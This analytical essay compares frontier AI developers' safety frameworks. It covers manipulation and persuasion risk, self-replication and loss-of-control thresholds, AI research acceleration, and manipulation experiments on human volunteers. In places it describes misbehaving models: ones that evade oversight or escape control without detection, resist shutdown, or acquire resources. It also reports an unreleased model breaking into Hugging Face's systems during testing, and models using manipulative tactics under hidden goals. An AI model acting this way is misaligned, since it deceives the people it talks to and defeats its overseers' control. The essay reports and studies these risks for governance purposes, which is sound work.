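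Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave certain risks a lower priority just as their systems seemed to be getting closer to posing them. The Medium scores give some support to her concern, because OpenAI's obligations began at the next level up. But they don't show why OpenAI made the change, and it kept tracking cyberattacks and biological weapons, where its models were also improving and safeguards were likely to cost more.

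An AI safety researcher at another organisation, whom Goldman and Kahn quote anonymously, also defended the removal. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than the risk of helping with a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that is good at this might also be good at spreading such theories, and a test of persuasive skill would give it a high score whichever way it was used.

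The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the company as very untrustworthy on safety, but a footnote also endorses removing persuasion. It expresses some concern about manipulation and deception, but less about the changes in people's opinions that OpenAI had focused on. OpenAI made roughly the same distinction when it kept deception in its Research Categories and dropped mass persuasion.

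Monitoring also has a practical advantage over testing in this domain. A request for a moving speech about immigration looks the same whether it comes from a candidate's speechwriter or a foreign intelligence service, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless for ordinary politics. An influence operation becomes visible through a pattern, such as hundreds of linked accounts that produce the same message under different names. A company can see that pattern only once people are using the model, and it can then close the accounts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues similarly that a developer that keeps the model on its own servers will probably notice small-scale biological or cyber misuse before large-scale misuse occurs, and can withdraw the model. That reasoning seems to fit a slow influence campaign even better than a biological attack.

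The measures aimed at society as a whole are more limited. OpenAI helps steer C2PA, a coalition that sets technical standards for recording where media came from, and it supported bills on the subject in Florida and California. Such records can help a viewer who doesn't know that a video is synthetic, but they do little for someone who knowingly confides in a chatbot and gradually adopts the views its operator wants to spread.

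OpenAI also lists usage monitoring among the safeguards for its Tracked Categories, which have capability thresholds. When a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI has to write a Safeguards Report that sets out how misuse could happen and how well each protection works, and the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the protections are sufficient. OpenAI may use the same kind of monitoring for persuasion, but the framework doesn't require it to show that the monitoring works.

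A developer will also struggle to decide how much to monitor a model if it doesn't know what the model can do. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Watching a model in a laboratory is different from watching customers for propaganda, but a developer that doesn't measure persuasion could also underestimate its model and monitor too little.

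### Harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, European rules seemed to be moving in the same direction. Goldman and Kahn reported complaints from some members of the European Parliament that the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. But the final Code requires signatories, including OpenAI, to assess harmful manipulation.

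OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The document is both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and the public summary, under the EU Code, of a fuller safety and security framework. It covers the four risks that the Code specifies, including harmful manipulation, so the Code is the most likely reason that manipulation returned, thirteen months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

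OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. The phrase comes from the Code, which refers to "behaviour or beliefs". OpenAI left out beliefs, as well as the Code's explicit reference to manipulating individuals who make high-stakes decisions. The examples aren't exhaustive, so the definition could still cover a model that deceives a central banker, but OpenAI focuses on mass campaigns.

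OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. In a short paragraph on manipulation, it calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is so new, and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still at an early stage of developing a way to assess manipulation. It believes many of the risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand.

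The novelty of the field can't fully explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI wrote three tiers for loss of control, even though it calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, but still published a definition. OpenAI had already published a four-level persuasion scale in 2023, and could have presented a revised version as provisional.

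OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and this rule formally covers manipulation. It decides what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each risk and adding a safety margin. Because manipulation has no tier, the public can't tell what finding about manipulation would stop a release.

The published approach is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires a manipulation tier and evaluation before a new model goes on the market. Monitoring after release can't replace that evaluation. OpenAI may still be meeting its commitments, since the unredacted version could contain a tier or a test plan. OpenAI has also committed to reassessing the document at least once a year, so the entry on manipulation may become more specific.

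Persuasion has therefore returned only in part. OpenAI again names it as a serious risk, under a different heading and with an emphasis on organised campaigns, but it has not changed the Preparedness Framework or published a capability level at which it must act.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The immediate reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence about Astra's skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in the framework, which dated mostly from 2023.

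OpenAI said the new version would bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, and would better reflect future models' abilities and the environments they operate in. It planned to involve outside organisations, but gave no publication date and didn't mention persuasion or manipulation. The changes it described concern what a model might do during training and testing, such as gaining unauthorised access to other systems, so they give little reason to expect a new persuasion category.

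By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published the revised framework. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the text again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and linked to the April 2025 framework as the basis for that finding. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for each stage from research to public release, which is much of what the revision is meant to cover.

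OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists the same three Tracked Categories as version 2: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes formal findings from the card that assign levels for those three categories and none for persuasion.

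## How do developers define critical levels for self-replication and AI research?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for autonomous replication in their first frameworks, but none has a binding one in its main framework today. All three have thresholds for AI research automation, which they define by the jobs a model can do, by how fast research is moving, or by both.

### From self-sufficient models to severe harm

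The early definitions were about whether a model could keep itself running. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was Critical for autonomy if it could support itself and replicate outside the company's control with minimal human instruction. Version 1.0 of Google's framework, from May 2024, set an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Neither definition required the model to cause harm, so a model that did freelance programming and spent its fees on servers for more copies would have met both.

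In 2023, Anthropic set a threshold for early signs of self-replication, based on tasks it regarded as placeholders. In version 2.0 of its framework, from October 2024, it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing but didn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Google dropped its autonomy level in version 2.0 of its own framework, in February 2025. In version 3.1, Google still mentions in passing that its security measures also protect against a model copying itself out of the company.

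OpenAI still defines autonomous replication, but only as a Research Category. Its 2025 definition is much more demanding than the 2023 one. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, and acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations. It must also be able to commit crimes that add up to severe harm, and do all of this without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories. The definition covers both a model that is instructed to do this and one that acts on its own initiative.

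The freelance programmer no longer qualifies, because it breaks no laws and hurts nobody. A model that pays for its servers through petty fraud doesn't qualify either, unless the total stolen becomes enormous. If each copy stole $1,000 a day, about 550,000 copies would have to run for a year to steal $200 billion, roughly the low end of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. Whether a model could do that depends on its skill, how much hardware it could find, and how quickly banks and the police responded. A tester can watch a model rent a server and install a copy of itself, but would have to guess at the available hardware and the outside response.

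OpenAI probably excluded tracked capabilities to avoid counting the same danger twice, since it can treat a model that spreads by breaking into data centres as a cybersecurity risk. But breaking into computers is one of the most obvious ways for a model to get hardware without paying, so the definition omits a likely form of replication. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether hacking skills below its High threshold for cyberattacks count as tracked. If they do, a model that spread by fairly simple hacking might meet neither the definition of self-replication nor the High threshold for cyberattacks.

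OpenAI's listed response to self-replication is to make it a Tracked Category. If OpenAI waited until a model could self-replicate, it would be writing its first thresholds for replication after a model had already passed any sensible one.

### Models that evade control

Some of the concern about replication now appears in levels for loss of control. Google's TCL for misalignment concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model could reach this level without being able to replicate itself. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from its own employees using the model for sensitive work.

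OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines three loss of control tiers by a model's skill at long tasks and at deception. A model in the lowest tier does multi-step work below expert level and deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to. A model in the highest tier outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can escape human control without its developer reliably noticing. OpenAI's examples for the highest tier include acquiring resources and expanding capacity against active countermeasures, which is close to replication but is only one possible sign that people can no longer control a model.

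### OpenAI's High and Critical levels for AI research

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with those researchers' situation in 2024. Such assistants would help researchers write and test more code, but wouldn't necessarily double the speed of research, because researchers would have the same number of chips for experiments and senior people would still have to decide what is worth trying.

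To apply the threshold, OpenAI has to estimate how much those imaginary assistants would have contributed. Counting the work that models do isn't enough. In September, OpenAI said that AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation (Fortune, 2026). It also said it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. An intern needs more direction than a mid-career engineer, so even a large amount of intern-level work might not have the same impact.

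Other measures have similar problems. METR (2026) cites a staff estimate that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made people about four times as productive, and an eightfold rise in the lines of code they merged. It warns that self-reports should be treated with great caution and that lines of code are hard to relate to research productivity.

OpenAI requires only stronger security controls at the High level for self-improvement, while at the High level for cyberattacks it also requires safeguards against misuse and misaligned models. It treats High self-improvement mainly as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical level.

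OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI doesn't define further. The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

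One indicator could be met without the other. If people still chose the research directions but AI made progress five times as fast, the lagging indicator would be met without full automation. A superhuman research agent might not speed up progress fivefold if its experiments had to wait for chips. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". That doesn't show whether research is fast enough to meet the lagging indicator.

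### Google's and Anthropic's levels

Google has two critical capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than "historical rates". A newly trained model therefore can't reach this level until someone has used it for research.

Earlier versions of Google's framework gave example numbers, a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress in version 1.0 and a doubling relative to 2020–2024 in version 2.0. Version 3.1 gives neither a number nor a baseline period, so Google has to decide how much acceleration is substantial and which years count as historical. If Google included recent years in the baseline, the standard would rise as AI research sped up, and a gradual acceleration might never count as substantial.

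The automation level describes a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. "Any" presumably means every such team, so a model that could automate the work of all but one would not reach the level. Neither would a model that can do everything the researchers do but needs ten times their budget.

Google can use its own research progress as evidence for both levels because it doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. For misuse risks, by contrast, it has to allow for outsiders who put much more effort into bringing out a model's dangerous abilities than its testers did.

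Google's safeguards for these levels are stricter than those for manipulation. On a scale based on the RAND Corporation's security levels, Google recommends level 3 for acceleration, level 4 for automation, and level 2+ for manipulation. It requires deployment safeguards for both public release and high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a single threshold for AI research, covering a model that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic split this into two thresholds in March 2025. In February 2026, the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not replace an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that possibility and that the assessment was more subjective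 than it would like.

Later that month, version 3.0 described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean that researchers became twice as productive. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

The two readings can give very different results. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Part of the gap may exist because people overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if their estimates are right, faster staff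 can't shorten an experiment that takes a month to run.

Anthropic can also judge whether its threshold has been met by what it expects to happen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which the company based its determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. OpenAI's lagging indicator refers to progress that a model has already caused.

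### How much progress a speed-up brings

At a constant pace, progress equals speed multiplied by time. The table shows how long the progress made in a period of faster research would have taken at the old pace.

| Time at the faster pace | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at five times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
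| 12 months | 2 years | 5 years |

In six months at five times its old pace, a developer would make two and a half years' worth of progress, which is two years more than it would have made anyway.

These calculations need a scale on which equal steps represent equal progress. Anthropic offered one in version 2.0, based on effective training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold per year from early 2018 to early 2024. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of that growth into one, multiplying effective compute by 35 twice, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

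OpenAI measures progress in model generations. It gives four weeks as an example of producing a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which implies that a generation then took about 20 weeks. At one generation every four weeks, OpenAI would produce three in three months and six or seven in six months. Outside reviewers would struggle to keep up. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, long enough at that pace for nearly three new generations.

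Anthropic's twofold threshold gives much earlier warning than OpenAI's fivefold one if the company acts on a forecast or if research speeds up gradually. But if Anthropic waited a full year to confirm the doubling, two years of progress would accumulate first. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, three months would bring 15 months of progress, and six months would bring two and a half years. If progress settled at four times the 2024 pace, OpenAI's lagging indicator would never be met, although every year would bring four years of progress.

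The baselines also differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of model capabilities. The best score on this index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. If the earlier pace counts as 1, the 2024 average was about 1.7, so five times the 2024 average is more than eight times the earlier pace. Anthropic's 2018–2024 baseline mostly predates the change. If the earlier pace on Epoch's index is typical of that whole period, Anthropic's threshold was only slightly above the pace that leading models had already reached by late 2024.

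### Does the fivefold test fire too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lagging indicator would be met only after about three years' worth of progress. The critic takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that research jumps straight to five times its normal pace and stays there. That gives two and a half years of progress, which the critic rounds up to three.

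The total depends heavily on the choice of six months. With three months, it falls to 15 months of progress. The assumption of a sudden jump favors OpenAI, as the critic acknowledges. If research instead sped up steadily from the normal pace to five times that pace over a year, that year would bring three years of progress, and six months at the fivefold pace would bring another two and a half. By the time the indicator was met, five and a half years of progress would have accumulated in 18 months. The total would be higher if research kept speeding up during those last six months, which the critic thinks likely.

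OpenAI would also have to stop if it had a superhuman research agent, which might happen before the lagging indicator is met, so it would not necessarily wait three years. The critic dismisses this second indicator because a model that outperforms the best human researchers would already be too dangerous for this to serve as a first warning. That is a fair objection to the threshold as a whole.

OpenAI also promises to apply additional safeguards during development to models that it forecasts will reach Critical. If it saw research accelerating, it could act before the several months were over. But OpenAI makes the forecast itself, and its requirement to halt development applies only once a model has reached the threshold.

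The word "sustainably" is also ambiguous. The critic takes it to mean that the fast pace must actually last for several months. OpenAI could instead mean a pace that it judges it could keep up for that long, in which case it might make the finding after a single four-week generation, when only about 20 weeks of progress had accumulated. The word "lagging" fits the critic's reading better, but OpenAI hasn't said which it means.

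The critic also objects to what the post calls an escape hatch, a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and find that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. The critic is right that OpenAI would judge the risk itself, but the clause also requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the other developer.

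The critic's preferred remedy is independent evaluation. In OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.5 model, self-improvement was the only Tracked Category without an external evaluator. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that outsiders can investigate research acceleration if a company gives them access to its data. It also shows how much they depend on the company, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

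### Can anyone measure a fivefold speed-up?

The critic's other main objection is that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to tell when two improvements are equivalent. One company might measure a generation by benchmark scores and another by the tasks a model can do. OpenAI gives only the example of o1 and o3, and the gap between them varied from test to test.

The critic argues that progress is hard to measure, citing an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, every 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is roughly three times the bottom, so the critic suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the margin of error.

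That probably overstates the problem. If the estimates of the old and new pace were each this uncertain, with independent errors, a measured fivefold speed-up would be consistent with a true speed-up of about 2 to 11 times. OpenAI couldn't tell whether it had passed the fivefold mark, but it would know that research had sped up a great deal. The error could be larger if OpenAI had only a few months of data on the new pace. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, but a mistaken assumption that affected both periods equally would cancel out in the comparison.

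The answer can depend on the choice of measure, as OpenAI's own data show. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each one predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 per year since February 2026, a sevenfold acceleration. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores. The two figures come from different companies, and neither uses 2024 alone as its baseline. Still, it would be risky to assume that the same speed-up on two different measures is equivalent.

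Even a reliable sevenfold figure wouldn't show that the lagging indicator had been met, because the indicator requires the model to cause the faster progress. OpenAI attributes the drop in loss mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of research and unused computing power took effect at once. If so, the loss would have fallen steeply even without help from AI, and the company may not be able to repeat the improvement.

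To apply its threshold, OpenAI would need to estimate how fast it would have progressed without its models. Suppose it is moving at seven times the 2024 pace and would have reached four times that pace with people and chips alone. The models have then made research less than twice as fast, even though the overall pace is more than five times that of 2024. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it would count this as a fivefold speed-up caused by the model.

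The critic would replace the test with a time horizon. OpenAI would halt development when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, at the 50% success rate METR uses. Two months is the critic's rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. The critic admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks having a concrete commitment is more important.

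This threshold is clearer than OpenAI's, but METR can't currently measure it. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and in May 2026 METR considered its tasks unreliable above 16 hours. The critic estimates that there are roughly two years to prepare, with time horizons doubling every three and a half months. But at that rate, a model would go from 16 hours to 330 in about 15 months.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had made a specified advance in monitoring and understanding AI behaviour. A developer can measure perplexity directly, without estimating how fast research is moving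 or what caused that pace. Choosing the limits is difficult because, as Pachocki acknowledges, nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

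## How is manipulation tested, and has any model reached the threshold?

An attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so a computer can't check it the way it can check whether a model's program works. Researchers sometimes have a second model play the person, which costs little and shows which tactics the first model uses, but not whether they would work on a human. Testing that requires volunteers, and for ethical reasons the published experiments measure only changes in opinion and small decisions about money. Developers therefore have to estimate how much severe harm could follow.

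### OpenAI's ratings in 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion, judging that it had marginally crossed over from Low. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) bases this rating on a test that compared the persuasive effect of the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with that of articles by professional writers. The model's material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons.

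OpenAI rated the model's voice as Low risk after testing it on more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. Recordings of the model shifted opinions 78% as much as recordings of humans did, and conversations with the model shifted them 65% as much as conversations with humans. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, almost none of the effect remained.

OpenAI also rated o1, an early reasoning model, Medium in December 2024. One test used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human evaluators judged o1's replies more persuasive than roughly 80–90% of those from forum users. In other tests, o1 tried to get a second model to hand over money or say a secret codeword. Those tests involved no humans, so they couldn't show whether people would fall for the same tricks.

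GPT-4o and o1 stayed at Low for model autonomy. The first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy was o3-mini, in January 2025, about half a year after persuasion reached Medium. But OpenAI based the two ratings on different measures. It compared the models' persuasiveness with that of ordinary human writing, and raised o3-mini's autonomy rating because of its coding and research engineering.

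### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, which Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. They ran separate studies on public policy, finance and health in each country.

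The study defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. The study measures how often people change their beliefs or behaviour ("efficacy") separately from how often the model uses manipulative tactics ("propensity").

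Each participant began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the participant to one of three conditions:

- In the non-AI baseline, the participant read a set of cards that favoured one side.
- Under non-explicit steering, the participant talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The model's instructions told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
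- Under explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it.

The policy studies covered topics such as police use of facial recognition and funding for high-speed rail. Participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small real bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and could ask for professional advice or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds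 and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The study counts a participant as having changed sides if their opinion crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the side that the model or cards favoured. Participants who already leaned that way could only be counted as strengthening their belief, which required moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. These yes-or-no measures are simple but crude, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as changing sides while a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

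The table gives the percentage of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. Each cell lists the percentage for the cards first, then for non-explicit steering, then for explicit steering.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, among those who began opposed | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Strengthened belief, among the rest | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
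| Signed a petition or sought advice | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Committed money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which make them look larger than percentages do. In finance, the odds of changing sides were 3.44 times as high under explicit steering as with cards (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.51), but the share of people who changed sides was less than twice as high, at 65% compared with 35%. The odds ratios were 2.10 for public policy and 1.42 for health.

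The model changed behaviour less than belief. It significantly increased petition signing in the policy studies and the share of people who staked their bonus in the finance studies. The increase in donations was too small to distinguish from chance, and neither kind of action changed significantly in the health studies. Staking a bonus of about a dollar isn't necessarily harmful, since participants believed the money might double.

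The health results partly reflect the cards the model was compared with, which were written as focus group reviews and were more persuasive than the cards on policy or finance. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

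Because the cards were one-sided too, the experiment measures how much effect a conversation has beyond that of biased text. This suits Google's threshold, which counts only harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. But a world without generative AI would still have salespeople and political canvassers, and the study did not compare the model with human persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues cite other experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants or people paid to persuade, so such a comparison would not necessarily have made the model look harmless.

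Results from India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely to take an action, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A developer that tests a model in only one country could therefore misjudge its effect elsewhere.

### Do manipulative tactics work better?

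To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. They had first checked this automated judge against more than 5,000 human annotations. The tested model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its responses under explicit steering, and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, when it had no instructions to use them.

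Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative responses as non-explicit steering, but this made little difference to the outcome. On public policy, 49% of initially opposed participants changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a gap that could easily be chance. In the other studies, explicit steering worked better for some beliefs, most clearly in health, where it raised the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%.

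Participants were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and its failure.

These results make the word "manipulative" in Google's threshold harder to apply. A model instructed not to deceive anyone was nearly as effective on public policy as one instructed to manipulate, so much of the measured effect may be ordinary persuasion by a model with a hidden aim. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy", since it doesn't separate people who responded to manipulation from people who responded to good arguments.

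### What Google has found about its own models

Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation CCL. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is based on an earlier, smaller version of the same experiment, with 610 participants in Britain. Of these, 421 talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

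Google added that the results "did not near alert thresholds", but it gave no figure for the manipulation alert threshold, so readers can't tell how much larger the model's measured effect would have to be to cause concern. Google gave more detail about cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro passed the cyberattack alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, but Google judged it to be below the CCL, partly because it solved none of 13 more realistic ones.

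The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also fairly weak evidence that manipulation had not improved. If Google divided the 421 people evenly between the two models, the study could easily have missed a nine-percentage-point difference in the share who changed their minds. The behaviours it measured were donations and petitions, as in the later policy studies. Those later studies found much larger effects on beliefs about finance, so the assessment Google published at release may not have covered the subject on which its model was most persuasive.

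Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, both with and without instructions to persuade. Google saw no sign that the increase made the model more effective, and based its decision mainly on efficacy because the CCL concerns what a model could achieve if misused.

An outside group also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful responses. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported a less reassuring result after testing whether models would try to argue for harmful positions when asked, including on radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did on the clearly harmful topics. In August 2025, even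 the most cautious model that Kowal and colleagues tested had tried in about a quarter of such cases.

Kowal and colleagues measure whether a model is willing to persuade, while Google's CCL concerns whether it would succeed. A model that always refuses could still be highly persuasive if someone found a way around its refusals. But a model that reached the CCL and was willing to argue for almost anything would be easier to misuse, because there would be few refusals to get around.

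Google's Gemini 4 series is much more capable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers manipulation in about 14 pages, including external testing. In the report's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Manipulation is not on that list, which suggests Google saw no comparable warning for it, though a level's absence from a summary is weaker evidence than a published score. Mowshowitz also complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant.

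xAI has started to assess manipulation too, even though its 2025 framework set no threshold for it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation beside weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity as a capability with both harmful and legitimate uses.

### Large experiments on political persuasion

Researchers outside the companies' safety teams have run even larger experiments on politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, using 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of those who talked with a persuasive model to those of a control group.

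Training a model specifically for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt added up to 27%. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual had less effect. The most persuasive models worked mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims. A model that combined the most effective techniques shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Roughly 30% of its checkable claims were inaccurate.

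Developers' tests can miss the effect of retraining a model. Akbulut and colleagues changed only Gemini's instructions, but someone who retrains a model might make it considerably more persuasive than a test of the standard version would show. Anyone with the hardware can do this when the model's weights are public.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether models could change voters' views of real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The US effect may have been smaller because most voters already had firm opinions about both candidates.

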